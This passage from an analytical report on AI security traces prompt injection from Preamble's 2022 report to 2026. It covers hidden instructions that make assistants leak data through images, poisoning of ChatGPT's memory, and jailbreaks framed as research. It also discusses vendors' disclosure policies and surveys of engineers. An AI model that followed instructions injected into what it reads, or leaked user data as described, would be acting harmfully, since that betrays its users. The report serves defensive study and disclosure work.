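All of these measures make the product less useful. People want an assistant that reads their mail and acts on it, and the rule forbids many of the things they would ask for. *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”*, an index page on Willison's blog, describes a talk he gave in October 2025 about getting "enormous value" from coding agents with as few restrictions as possible, while worrying deeply about the risks of running them that way. If Willison, who named the flaw, found the restrictions hard to live with, a product manager with competitors would be unlikely to find them easier.

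The history of SQL injection also suggests that companies would have shipped vulnerable products even if prompt injection had a fix. Researchers described SQL injection in the 1990s, and it has a reliable remedy, the parameterized query. Yet David C says attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites relied on SQL and few had protected themselves. Safer defaults made the flaw rare only after about a decade of break-ins and leaks. David C expects a similar wave of breaches from prompt injection if developers keep adding language models to most applications without designing for it. Developers would then have no equivalent remedy to adopt.

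### The private report

McHugh writes that Preamble kept the attack private because it was so simple and effective. That was normal practice in coordinated disclosure, but OpenAI had no patch to prepare in the meantime. The developers who were OpenAI's customers had much of the power to limit the damage, because they decided what text went into each prompt and what their programs did with the answer. A private email to OpenAI did not reach them or the other companies training language models. CSET's advice to report machine-learning flaws to users as well as vendors fits this case well.

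Still, the silence lasted only about four months. The startup released its Twitter bot after Goodside and Willison had published, as did the makers of every assistant discussed below that could read email or browse the web. An earlier announcement would have given developers a few more months' notice, but it seems unlikely to have changed what they built in 2023, when they had the information and went ahead.

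### Rising stakes

In May 2022 OpenAI had a fairly good reason to wait. McHugh writes that prompt injection "did not pose a critical threat to AI customers" then. The models had no tools, memory or internet connection, so an attacker could do little more than make one produce forbidden text or mislabel a sentence. Preamble's founders did worry about what would happen if social media companies or armies came to rely on such labels. But Preamble has an incentive to stress the importance of its discovery, so its admission that the early risk was small is believable.

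The danger grew as companies added features. In 2023, OpenAI let ChatGPT browse the web and use plugins, which connect it to other companies' services. In November 2024, Anthropic introduced a standard way to connect models to outside data and tools. By late 2025, several companies offered browsers in which an assistant could click and type on the user's behalf, sometimes while logged in to the user's accounts. The expected harm from an attack is roughly the chance it works multiplied by the damage the assistant can do. Better training could lower that chance, but each new connection increased the possible damage. An attack that might previously have spoiled a translation could now send a user's email to the attacker.

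A company that had accepted the flaw in a chatbot needed to reconsider that decision each time it gave the chatbot something new to do. Companies rarely publish their internal discussions, so it's unclear how often they did this. Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, released a version with AI agents in September 2025. Within about a day, a researcher showed that hidden text in a PDF could make an agent send out a list of clients. The technique had been public for more than two years, so either nobody at Notion had tested for it or the company had decided to accept the risk.

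OpenAI weighed the risk of prompt injection when it released its Atlas browser the following month. It shipped a more powerful product with some limits and accepted the remaining risk. The assistant in Atlas could not run code in the browser, download files or use saved passwords, and OpenAI had trained it to ask before taking many important actions. People could also run it while logged out of their accounts. Willison complained that the launch announcement explained little about prompt injection, and OpenAI's head of security published an explanation the next day.

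### The same leak, one product at a time

Security researchers kept finding that prompt injection caused the same data leak in new products. An assistant would read hidden instructions and then leak private data by displaying images from outside servers. In *Trust No AI*, Johann Rehberger (2024) lists eleven products in which he found and reported this leak. Five belonged to Google and three to Microsoft, including one from its subsidiary GitHub. The others were ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and the chat service Discord.

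Many of the vendors responded, though some took months. In December 2023, Rehberger reported a leak in Google's NotebookLM, a tool for asking questions about one's own documents. The flaw was still open when he published in April 2024. Willison later added a note to *51 items tagged “promptinjection”* that Google deployed a fix on April 18. Microsoft took from February to July 2024 to fix a related leak in its office assistant, which passed data through a link that the user had to click. In June 2023, Rehberger reported to Google an attack that made the assistant in Google Docs show users a scam message. It was still unresolved when he wrote in December 2024.

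OpenAI had a harder time with ChatGPT. Willison noted that it began to address the image leak around December 2023, but Rehberger found that month that the fix was incomplete and left the mobile apps exposed. The Mac app that OpenAI released in 2024 lacked the protection too. In May 2024, OpenAI gave ChatGPT a long-term memory, and Rehberger found that a malicious web page could plant instructions in it. Memory had nothing to do with images, but it made the leak much more serious. In apps where the leak was still open, an attacker could keep copying a user's later conversations instead of just one.

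Vendors acted on most of these reports, usually by closing the route through which data escaped, which Willison considers the easiest part of the problem to remove. But fixing one product's chat window doesn't protect the next product unless the company requires every team to apply the same fix. Google received reports of the same leak in 2023 and 2024 for products built by different teams. In September 2025, the security company Noma reported a leak of this type in Salesforce's AI agent. Salesforce had a list of outside addresses from which its pages could load images, but the registration of one listed domain had expired, and the researchers bought it. Salesforce corrected the list and then restricted which links its agent could produce.

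### Can anyone solve it?

David C of the NCSC wrote on December 8, 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated, and told buyers to beware of any product that claims to stop it. Two weeks later OpenAI compared the problem to web scams and conceded that it is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and that the agent in Atlas increased the attack surface (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) acknowledges that a browser agent becomes a more valuable target as it does more for its user. In March 2026, three years and ten months after its first email, Preamble was still urging companies not to treat prompt injection as solved.

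OpenAI and the NCSC differ more on what to do in the meantime. OpenAI trains automated attackers to find weaknesses in Atlas before criminals do, and uses the results to improve the model and the safeguards around it. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it's had to protect its Atlas AI browser* quotes the company as optimistic that a fast cycle can keep reducing the real-world risk. The NCSC puts more weight on ordinary software that restricts what the assistant can do, whatever the model produces.

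Willison doubts that reducing the risk is enough. He argues that 99% is a failing grade in security because an attacker will look for the remaining 1%. If a defense blocks 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%, chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and a company that watches for failed attacks may catch the attacker early, as David C recommends. But hidden text on a popular web page can reach thousands of assistants at almost no cost. OpenAI's comparison with scams is reasonable for an assistant whose mistakes are small and reversible, as many losses from ordinary fraud are, but it is less reassuring for an assistant that can empty a bank account.

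### Losses so far and the Binance theft

For several years the known losses from prompt injection were small, so companies had little financial reason to slow down, even though researchers had demonstrated what an attacker could do. In January 2024 the delivery company DPD switched off its customer-service bot after customers found that it would swear on request. In September 2025 Willison told the *Economist* that nobody had yet stolen millions of dollars through prompt injection, and worried that people might not take the danger seriously until somebody did.

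A theft in late October 2026 at first looked like it might be the kind of attack Willison had feared. Hackers took $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, using one of its internal AI tools in the attack. AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026), a Reuters report whose headline gives the sum in Singapore dollars, summarizes Binance's first account. In June an employee who worked on the exchange's wallets downloaded a tool the hackers had tampered with. In September another engineer downloaded malicious code after a sham job interview. On October 20 the attacker used a compromised computer and the AI tool to gain control of two wallet developers' machines, and nine days later used one of those machines to start the theft.

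Ori Segal, who runs a security company, says in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the AI tool was the only new part of the attack and that no other step needed AI. He also calls the hack the first large incident to publicly raise the question of what hackers can do with a victim's own AI tools. If he is right, no earlier loss of this size had been traced to prompt injection.

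Neither Segal nor the Reuters report mentions prompt injection or explains what the attacker did with the tool. Attackers use prompt injection when they cannot instruct an assistant directly and have to hide instructions in text it reads. An attacker who already controls an engineer's computer may be able to type instructions to the tool as the engineer would. The theft therefore does not count as a known loss from prompt injection, though a fuller account from Binance could change that. If the tool followed instructions from a stolen account, a model immune to prompt injection would have followed them too, and Binance's mistake was to give the tool enough access to reach other engineers' machines.

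## Do AI companies accept reports of AI flaws from outside?

Some AI companies have no public channel for reporting a flaw, not even an email address like the one Preamble used. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) looked for the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 96 of them, or 36%, had no such channel.

The researchers selected vendors from nine product categories listed by Gartner, a market-research firm, including model providers, code assistants and data science platforms. They excluded companies that only had a chatbot on their website. For each vendor, they searched bug bounty platforms, a directory of the files where websites publish security contacts, search engines and the company's own pages. They may have missed a few channels, but someone trying to report a flaw would probably have missed them too. They divided the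 168 policies and contact notices they found into elements such as scope, rewards and legal protection, and searched them for AI terms. Two researchers independently coded the same 100 AI passages and agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. One of them then coded the rest.

Of the 264 vendors, 40% ran a bug bounty, 16% accepted reports without paying for them, and 8% gave only a contact address. Only 48 vendors (18%) mentioned AI risks in their policies. Model providers were the best prepared, with about half mentioning AI flaws and only 8% lacking a reporting channel. Among data science platforms, 68% had no reporting channel, perhaps because outsiders cannot easily access those products.

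Piao and colleagues sort the vendors into three profiles. They call 46 "proactive" because their policies address AI flaws and offer some way to report them. Nine of these encourage such reports, 29 simply list AI products or flaws, and eight, including OpenAI at the time, send AI reports to a separate channel that pays nothing. Another 115 vendors are "silent": they accept security reports, but their policies don't mention AI. The other 103 are "restrictive", a misleading name because 96 of them have no reporting channel and only seven expressly refuse AI reports. Silent vendors may still fix AI flaws, as Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, did when it patched a prompt injection that let an attacker run code. The study's counts don't quite agree, because the 46 proactive vendors and the seven that refuse add up to 53 whose policies mention AI, not the study's figure of 48.

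### Which flaws are in scope?

Vendors' policies treat different AI flaws very differently. The table shows how many times they accepted or excluded some of these flaws. Model extraction means copying a model by studying its answers, jailbreaking means getting around a model's safeguards, and hallucination means a model stating falsehoods as fact.

| Flaw | Accepted | Excluded | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
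| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 | 14% |

These percentages are based on very few policies. If two of the policies that accept reports of prompt injection had excluded them, the share accepting them would have been 57%. The figure for hallucination, which the study gives as 14% in one place and 17% in another, is based on a single policy. Ten of the 264 vendors, fewer than 4%, expressly invited reports of prompt injection, the best-known flaw in language models.

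Vendors nearly always accept flaws that their policies define by result, such as a stranger reading a customer's files, but they are much less consistent about flaws defined by the technique used on the model. A researcher whose prompt injection exposes private data may therefore do better to report the exposure than the injection. Vendors also seem more willing to hear about threats to their own property. Google, for example, explained its interest in model extraction by noting that AI models often contain sensitive intellectual property.

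Some vendors gave reasons for their exclusions. Eight wanted evidence of a real security impact, and seven said that the model was behaving as expected. Five objected that the problem could not be reproduced reliably, four considered the risk low, and two, including OpenAI, said they could not patch the problem. The objection about reproducibility is weak, because an engineer can measure how often an attack works and check whether a change makes it work less often.

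Google also argues that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session. That is reasonable when someone gets a chatbot to swear at him, but less so when he asks for instructions for a weapon, because the weapon could hurt other people.

### Do policies lag behind research and harm?

Piao and colleagues compared the vendors' policies with 320 incidents from a public database, which involved 47 of the vendors, and with papers from four security conferences. (The number of papers is 260 in the abstract and 359 in the methods section.) Researchers published the first model extraction attack in 2016, but no vendor said it accepted reports of such attacks until Google and Microsoft did in 2023. The first policy to mention AI belonged to the travel site Tripadvisor, which declared its AI product out of scope in December 2018. About 70% of policy changes concerning AI came in 2023 and 2024, compared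 with 45% of the incidents and 46% of the papers.

This suggests that vendors lag, but the date a company changed its policy is weak evidence of when it began to deal with a flaw. The researchers acknowledge that a vendor may already have accepted such reports under its general rules, or had its own staff looking for the problem. The incident database relies on news reports and public submissions, so it contains a lot of offensive or false output and probably misses break-ins that companies fixed quietly. Even so, only 5% of vendors accepted reports about discrimination, toxic content and misinformation, which made up 41% of the incidents.

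Piao and colleagues write that Asana, which makes project-management software, accepted reports of prompt injection in June 2020, and elsewhere that it published a special note on the subject that March. The year is almost certainly wrong, because Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in September 2022. The researchers worked from archived pages and change logs, and may have recorded the page's date instead of the note's. They use the 2020 date to argue that vendors reacted much faster to language-model flaws than to model extraction. Without it, the argument depends mainly on the burst of policy changes from 2023 onward.

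### One warning to many companies

A policy describes which reports a company is willing to receive, but its staff may do more or less than the company has promised. Researchers can learn more about what companies actually do by sending the same warning to many of them and comparing the responses.

McDonald and Bar Or (2025), who both work at Microsoft, did this in *Whisper Leak* with a flaw in how chatbots deliver their answers. Most chatbots send an answer a few words at a time. Encryption hides the words but not the size and timing of the data packets, which vary with the subject. McDonald and Bar Or asked 28 models 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, 100 times each. They mixed in 11,716 unrelated questions and trained a classifier to recognize the subject from the encrypted traffic alone. They projected that, if one conversation in 10,000 were about money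 laundering, then for 17 of the models an eavesdropper could pick out a fifth of those conversations without flagging any others. A government that controls a network could use the same method to find people discussing a forbidden subject.

The researchers began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI had dealt with the problem by August, Mistral by September and Microsoft by October. By November, other providers had declined to fix it, for various reasons, and several had not answered despite repeated reminders. The paper does not name the providers that declined or did not answer. It gives the number of providers notified as 28, but the 28 models in its results came from only 11 companies, so the researchers either contacted other companies too or counted models instead of providers.

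The companies that acted had a partial remedy available. Cloudflare, which runs a large share of the internet's traffic infrastructure, had started adding random text to its AI products' packets in March 2024, after other researchers showed that packet sizes could reveal what a chatbot was writing. OpenAI and Microsoft adopted similar padding only after hearing from McDonald and Bar Or. The padding lowered the classifier's score on one Microsoft-hosted model from 97.5% to 92.9%, which McDonald and Bar Or thought was probably enough to remove the practical risk for now. Some refusals may have been sensible, because the attack worked much less well on Amazon's models and most of Google's.

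A few years earlier, Nicholas Boucher and Ross Anderson of Cambridge University had reported two related flaws in the way computers encode text, only one of which concerned AI. The other, *Trojan Source*, uses invisible characters that control the direction of writing, so that a program looks harmless to a human reviewer while the computer runs something else. The researchers contacted 19 vendors, according to HotHardware's *Researchers Warn Trojan Source Attack Infects Open Source Code With Ghost Bugs*, and negotiated a 99-day embargo to allow time for repairs. Krebs on Security (2021) quotes them as saying that every recipient confirmed receipt and nine committed to a patch. Eleven recipients had bug bounties, and five of those paid an average of $2,246. More repairs seem to have followed, as Boucher (2024), in *Deception and defense from machine learning to supply chains*, credits the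 disclosure with patches to dozens of compilers, code editors and code repositories.

The AI flaw got a poorer reception. Boucher and his colleagues found that invisible or look-alike characters could change what a translation program or a filter for toxic comments read, without changing what a person saw. Piao and colleagues write that vendors of commercial language models responded little to the reports, and that most did not implement fixes at the time. A lack of remedies can't fully explain this, since Boucher proposes defenses against both flaws. The comparison is loose, though, because a hidden back door in widely used software is more alarming than a bad translation, and the two reports went to makers of different products.

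Boucher and Anderson's *Talking Trojan* (2022) analyzes the reporting process, comparing companies with nonprofits, and companies that handled reports themselves with those that outsourced the work. Their blog post of the same name on Light Blue Touchpaper (2022) describes how much effort it takes someone who finds a flaw to warn a whole industry. One vendor wants a web form, another uses a bounty platform, a third prefers email, and the maintainers of some operating systems have their own encrypted mailing list. Governments that offer to help prefer yet another system.

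For *Your Mailbox Is Mine* (2025), researchers told 67 vendors that their email assistants were open to prompt injection. All four makers of the software frameworks acknowledged the problem, but only 18 of the 63 makers of finished applications did. The reports led to 16 entries in the public catalog of software flaws, but the flaws were still unfixed when the researchers published, and they withheld the catalog numbers to avoid helping attackers.

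A report of model theft had a much better outcome. Before publishing *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Nicholas Carlini and his colleagues worked with the makers of all the affected products to have defenses in place, and sent advance copies to companies that might be affected. This fits the pattern in the policies, because the vendor was the victim.

| Warning | Recipients | Fixed or promised a fix | Declined | Did not answer |
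|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper Leak, June 2025 | 28 providers, by the researchers' count | OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft, by October 2025 | Some, unnamed | Several, unnamed |
| Trojan Source, 2021 | 19 vendors | Nine promised a patch by publication; more patches followed | Ten had made no promise by publication | None |
| Invisible characters in language systems | Vendors of commercial language models | A minority | Not recorded separately | Not recorded separately; little response overall |
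| Email assistants, 2025 | 67 vendors | None fixed by publication; some repairs under way | Not recorded | 45 had not formally acknowledged the flaw |
| Model theft, 2024 | Makers of all affected products | All | None | None |

### Researchers who do not report

Companies can only respond to the flaws that researchers report to them, and many researchers may not report any. In *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild*, Lent, Galinkin and colleagues (2025) reviewed 80 peer-reviewed papers on the security of language technology, published from 2019 to 2024. They looked for any mention of coordinated disclosure in the introduction, conclusion, ethics section, limitations and footnotes, then searched the full text for words such as "disclose", "contact" and "company". None of the papers reported attempting coordinated disclosure, and about half did not discuss ethics at all.

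Some of the researchers may have contacted vendors without mentioning it in their papers. Many also attacked models they had trained themselves, or older free ones such as Google's BERT, for which there may be no team to receive reports. But papers on attacks against newer commercial models, including OpenAI's, didn't mention disclosure either. The survey covers language-processing venues and leaves out security conferences, where disclosure is a long-standing practice, so it probably understates how often researchers across the whole field disclose flaws.

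Lent and colleagues suggest that the field's customs are part of the problem. Reviewers expect language researchers to test an attack on as many models as possible. A computer can run those tests overnight, but writing to each model's owner and answering the replies takes a person much longer. For a freely downloadable model, it may be unclear whom to tell. Lent and colleagues still recommend making a best effort, such as contacting the hosting site or the people who published the model.

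Other researchers choose not to report the flaws they find. *ADVERSA* (2026) describes jailbreaks of models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI that work by presenting a harmful request as academic research or a simulation. Its author told none of the companies, because the technique was already well known and did not depend on any one model. The paper also leaves out the exact prompts, which could help an attacker. This position is consistent, but it withholds prompts that a company would want for testing its next defense.

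### Does a flaw need a patch?

OpenAI excluded model behavior from its bug bounty because, it said, such problems are not "standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly". Bounties do work best for flaws that can be fixed for good, since nobody can collect for an ordinary bug once engineers patch it. But people can reword a jailbreak endlessly, so a vendor could pay for thousands of versions, and overwhelm the staff who triage reports, without making its model much safer.

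Vendors can also argue that people expect more of AI than of other software. Piao and colleagues give the example of a spell-checker, which nobody calls flawed for correcting an abusive letter. On that view, much of what people report as an AI vulnerability is an ordinary product doing what its user asked. Piao and colleagues also present the counterargument that flaws should be judged by their consequences. If private data leaks, the vendor should deal with the leak whether the cause was a faulty database command or a sentence in an email.

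These are good reasons not to pay for every report, but weaker reasons not to read them. As with prompt injection, a company that can't patch a flaw can still limit the damage. Lent and colleagues give the example of LAION-5B, a huge collection of images from the web that turned out to contain child sexual abuse material. Its makers took it offline, but developers had already trained image models on it, and a few lines of code couldn't fix those models. The developers had to choose between retraining their models and accepting the risk, which they could do only because someone had told them about the material.

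If no one is responsible for a flaw, no one has to decide whether to accept a report of it. *Trojan Source* started an argument over whether compilers, the programs that turn source code into something a computer can run, should guard against deceptive text. Some people thought separate checking tools should do this instead. But the Rust language's compiler already warned about look-alike letters in function names, so at least one team had taken on part of the job.

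Responsibility for AI products is similarly divided. Many companies build applications on another company's model, so an application maker that receives a report may be unable to change the model. The person who found the flaw may not know whose model it is. Piao and colleagues recommend that application makers either pass such reports on or say which model they use and where to send them. They also want companies at least to record offensive or false output and watch for trends, though they do not insist that vendors bring it into scope.

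### Jailbreak reports in 2026

The argument has since become more urgent, because the most capable models can give real help to someone planning an attack. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (August 2026), Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a definite route for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) excluded jailbreaks from their disclosure programs. Piao and colleagues had counted Google and Meta among the nine vendors that actively encouraged AI reports, so a vendor can encourage such reports and still exclude jailbreaks.

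In October 2025, Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak, one that works for many kinds of harmful request, to the safety address that xAI's bounty program gives for problems with its models. He included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, but received only an automated reply. Two months earlier, xAI had fixed the leak described in Whisper Leak. One report of each kind can't prove much about xAI, but the difference fits its scope rules, since only the leak was a conventional security problem.

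Google says that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. It relies on feedback buttons in its products to collect reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute that fixes must take so long, because some defenses can block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples. They tried the buttons and found that a user could flag a bad answer but could not explain the method that produced it, and got no acknowledgment. Even if a full fix takes as long as Google says, its engineers would need to know the method to begin.

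OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks that produce help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but a researcher must first be accepted into the program and sign a secrecy agreement. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks it has already fixed, unless it consents to publication. Keeping such material private makes sense because the model's answers may be dangerous long after the company has blocked the prompt. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep the full prompts and harmful answers secret, but they object that the agreements also stop researchers from describing their findings in general terms after a fix, and may stop them from warning another company whose model has the same weakness.

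Anthropic has been more open about jailbreaks for cyberattacks. The US government reportedly suspended access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of launch because of such a jailbreak, and Anthropic then set up a reporting channel that anyone can use without a secrecy agreement. It pays nothing, but researchers may tell other affected vendors and may publish once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave conclude that how open a channel is depends more on outside pressure than on the severity of the danger. The sequence of events supports this conclusion, though part of the difference could also be because publishing anything about biological weapons is more dangerous.

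Barton-Cooper and Gleave also suspect that some developers ignore reports for fear of lawsuits, because a record of a known danger could later help a plaintiff prove negligence. Legal scholars raised that possibility in 2024, but the two have no direct evidence that it explains why any particular report was ignored. Both find jailbreaks in their work and would benefit from more open rules. Their experience suggests that better access would solve only part of the problem. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests unreleased models for several developers and has contacts at others. He and Barton-Cooper write that the companies listen to him but dispute how serious his findings are, set their own timetables for repairs and don't promise to act.

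## Do the engineers who build AI systems know of the research and believe it?

Most engineers who build AI products never receive a report like the one Preamble sent to OpenAI. They learn about weaknesses from papers, courses, colleagues or the news, and must decide for themselves whether any of it applies to their own work. Since 2020, several research groups have asked such engineers about adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on systems that learn from data. These attacks include altering inputs to fool a classifier, tampering with training data (poisoning), and finding out whether a particular record was in that data (membership inference).

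Four of the studies were done before ChatGPT, when companies mostly used machine learning to classify, predict and recommend. They show how engineers received the warnings of the 2010s, but not what engineers know about prompt injection today.

### Four studies from before ChatGPT

In a study for Microsoft, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed the developer in charge of building models and the person in charge of security at each of 28 organizations. Eighteen had more than 1,000 employees, and 22 worked in fields such as finance, healthcare and cybersecurity, where one would expect caution. All 28 said that the security of their AI systems mattered to their business, but only five had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning and only six were ready to assign staff to the problem. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer, 22 lacked the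 tools to protect their systems. One security analyst, who worried mainly about phishing and malware, said that attacks on machine learning looked "futuristic".

When the interviewers asked which attack would hurt most, ten organizations chose poisoning and only two chose adversarial examples, the subject of most of the academic research. Siva Kumar and colleagues suspect this was because of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users taught to post abuse within a day of its release in 2016. One financial company cited the attack on Tay as an example of what it feared. Many security analysts also assumed that free machine-learning tools from companies like Google and Facebook had already been tested against attack. One of those tools was PyTorch, which at the time would run code hidden in a model file.

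Later in 2020, *I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems* (Boenisch, Battis and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 83 practitioners online, most of them in Europe. The questionnaire named and briefly explained four attacks, and 24% of respondents had heard of none of them. Although 65% called securing their models important or very important, they knew no more about attacks and defenses than the others (a correlation of 0.07). Knowledge rose with years of experience but not with academic degrees, and only 30% had learned anything about the subject at university. Some respondents, at companies of various sizes, said nobody was responsible for their models' security.

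These figures probably overstate what engineers knew. Of the 1,471 people who opened the survey, only 94 finished it, including students whose answers the researchers later removed. The researchers paid participants nothing and told them the survey was about security and privacy, so people who already cared about those subjects had more reason to finish.

Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning*, interviewed 15 people at European companies with fewer than 200 employees. (The paper dates the interviews to 2019 but says the pandemic moved them online, so they must have taken place later.) The participants drew their systems on a shared whiteboard and marked where an attacker might target them. Most had heard of the common attacks, though only one claimed to be familiar with any of them. They accepted that ordinary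 threats such as stolen passwords were real, but seven of the 15 doubted that anyone had the motive or the ability to attack their models. One, who worked in medicine, could not see what anybody would gain by fooling the company's model. Another, whose company let the public upload images, was not worried about poisoning because he had not yet seen much manipulation. A third, in cybersecurity, had seen many criminals commit fraud by exploiting gaps in AI systems, though the criminals had probably never heard of adversarial machine learning.

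Much the same team then ran a larger survey of 139 people for *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022). Of these, 17.3% had seen someone get around an AI system at work. Only five people, or 3.6%, described something that was clearly a threat specific to machine learning, and two of those described errors in self-driving vehicles that may not have been deliberate. In another case, a partner company's employees stalled or sabotaged their work labeling training data because they feared that automation would take their jobs. Few respondents, then, knew of an attack on a company like theirs, and about half thought an attack in the next 12 months unlikely or very unlikely. The reported cases exclude attacks that nobody noticed, and up to 35 of the respondents were academics with no industry experience, who had less chance to see one.

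### Why engineers who knew did little

In *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023) studied why companies had so few defenses. They hired 21 data scientists and engineers for interviews through a freelancing website without mentioning security, so the sample is less likely to favor people already interested in it. Nearly half did not know about adversarial attacks, and all but one had built no defense against them.

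Many participants thought security was someone else's job. One left it to "the security guys", another thought a bug would be the web developers' responsibility, and a third said the owner of the company would answer for a breach. A manager at a bank said his team had never worked on a project with the information security team. Earlier studies found the same attitude. Four of the 15 people whom Bieringer and colleagues interviewed passed responsibility to another team or to the client, and some of the organizations in the Microsoft study expected the company that hosted their models to deal with attacks. If everyone does this, every team in a company can receive a warning without anyone thinking it is their job to act on it.

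Engineers also often think about whole systems, while a typical paper attacks one model in isolation. In the whiteboard study, 11 of the 15 participants described a sequence of steps, and six described several models or several such sequences. If a paper shows that altered pixels fool a certain network, an engineer whose product passes each image through an upload filter, two models and a human reviewer cannot tell from the paper whether the attack would still work.

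Thinking about the whole system can also lead engineers to overlook an attack. One participant believed that poisoning his model would require breaking into Google's cloud, but an attacker might only need to upload bad data as an ordinary user. Mink and colleagues found that the teams responsible for different steps often knew little about each other's work. Some data scientists did not know how their data had been collected but assumed it was safe. Poisoning is hard to spot in such a company because the attack happens when the data is collected, while the damage appears only when the model is in use.

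Even engineers who understood the threat had other priorities. One said his project schedules were too short to leave time or energy for defenses. Another, who built financial models, said a bank would not accept any loss of accuracy, because errors cost it money. The research was also hard to use. A defense contractor, the only participant who recalled an assignment that took adversarial attacks into account, guessed that one in ten practitioners could read the academic papers. Several others had come across the subject only by chance, in podcasts, blogs or social media.

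### What has changed by 2026

The newest survey is too small to show a trend. For *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) questioned 12 professionals, some recruited at a conference in 2023. Those with a background in security were more concerned about attacks than those without, while a background in machine learning made no clear difference. The security finding is plausible, but the researchers ran six statistical tests on 12 people, and neither of the two security results would remain significant after the usual Bonferroni correction, which sets a stricter threshold when several tests are run. About two thirds of the professionals expected security measures to affect a model's accuracy more than its speed or general performance, so the old worry about accuracy persists at least in this group.

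The academic half of the comparison consisted of 15 students at Carnegie Mellon University, who tried two hacking exercises, one of which involved poisoning a chatbot's training data. Afterwards, more of them saw a connection between machine learning and security. But they had volunteered as security enthusiasts and answered different questions from the professionals, so the results are not a reliable basis for comparing industry with academia.

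No large survey seems to have replaced the early ones. In July 2025, *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* still cited the five-year-old survey by Boenisch and colleagues as evidence that practitioners' awareness was low.

Studies of products show more clearly what has changed. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) compared 59 academic papers with 21 commercial AI agents and 26 security plugins. It found that developers now deploy defenses, but mostly kinds that researchers seldom study, and don't use the methods that researchers favor. A lack of awareness alone therefore no longer explains the gap between research and practice.

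Responsibility for security has also shifted. In 2020, some organizations left it to the companies that supplied their models. According to *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026), agent developers often leave it to the language model, which they give vaguely worded prompts, or to users who cannot fully judge the risks.

### Ignorance or disbelief?

Engineers may ship a vulnerable product because they have never heard of an attack or because they think it irrelevant. A course or a clearly written notice could be enough for those who don't know about the attack. A notice will probably achieve little with engineers who have already dismissed it, because they need evidence about their own system, such as a demonstration that the attack works on it.

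| Study | Respondents | Did not know of the attacks | Doubted that they mattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siva Kumar and colleagues | 28 organizations | 23 had no working knowledge | Not counted |
| Boenisch and colleagues | 83 practitioners | 24% had heard of none of the four | Not asked |
| Bieringer and colleagues | 15 practitioners | Few; most had heard of the common attacks | 7 doubted the attackers' motive or ability |
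| Grosse and colleagues | 139 practitioners | Not a factor, since the survey described each attack | About half thought an attack within a year unlikely |
| Mink and colleagues | 21 practitioners | Nearly half | Several, not counted |

The survey by Grosse and colleagues best separates not knowing the research from not believing it. It described each attack in two sentences without naming it, then asked how relevant the attack was and why, so respondents did not need to know the research. Many still dismissed the attacks. The most common reason for dismissing poisoning, given by 14 people, was that no outsider could reach their data. Nine said it did not apply to their product, and eight doubted that anyone would bother. For altered inputs, the corresponding counts were 11, 10 and seven. The researchers also included an invented attack, in which a pattern in the training data deletes the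 model. Respondents rated it less relevant than the real ones, which suggests that they considered the descriptions rather than dismissing every attack automatically.

The evidence points slightly more to disbelief than to complete ignorance. Most respondents in two of the studies had heard of at least some attacks, and many people dismissed an attack even after a researcher had explained it. They rarely disputed that the attacks worked, but they doubted that anyone could or would use them against their product.

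Some of that doubt came from shallow knowledge. One participant in the study by Mink and colleagues knew about adversarial examples but thought that an attacker would first have to break into his company's internal systems. But his company let outsiders send inputs to its models, which can be enough for an attack. He would count as a disbeliever in a survey, but he needed a better explanation. Teaching may well help such people. The 40 respondents who told Grosse and colleagues that they knew about adversarial machine learning were more worried about the real attacks and reported more safeguards. The researchers point out that worry could instead have led people to read about the subject. Respondents who had seen someone get around an AI system also reported more safeguards.

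Other engineers were probably right to be unconcerned. One company collected its own training data in clinical studies, where an outsider would have little chance to tamper with it. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) suggests that practitioners may have worried little because the danger was small, since companies gave outsiders so little access to their models. None of the surveys or interview studies tested the respondents' systems, so they can't show how often the doubters were mistaken, or whether those who said they were concerned had protected their systems. The most common excuse, that no outsider could reach the model's data, could be reasonable in 2022, but it doesn't hold for an assistant that reads email from strangers.

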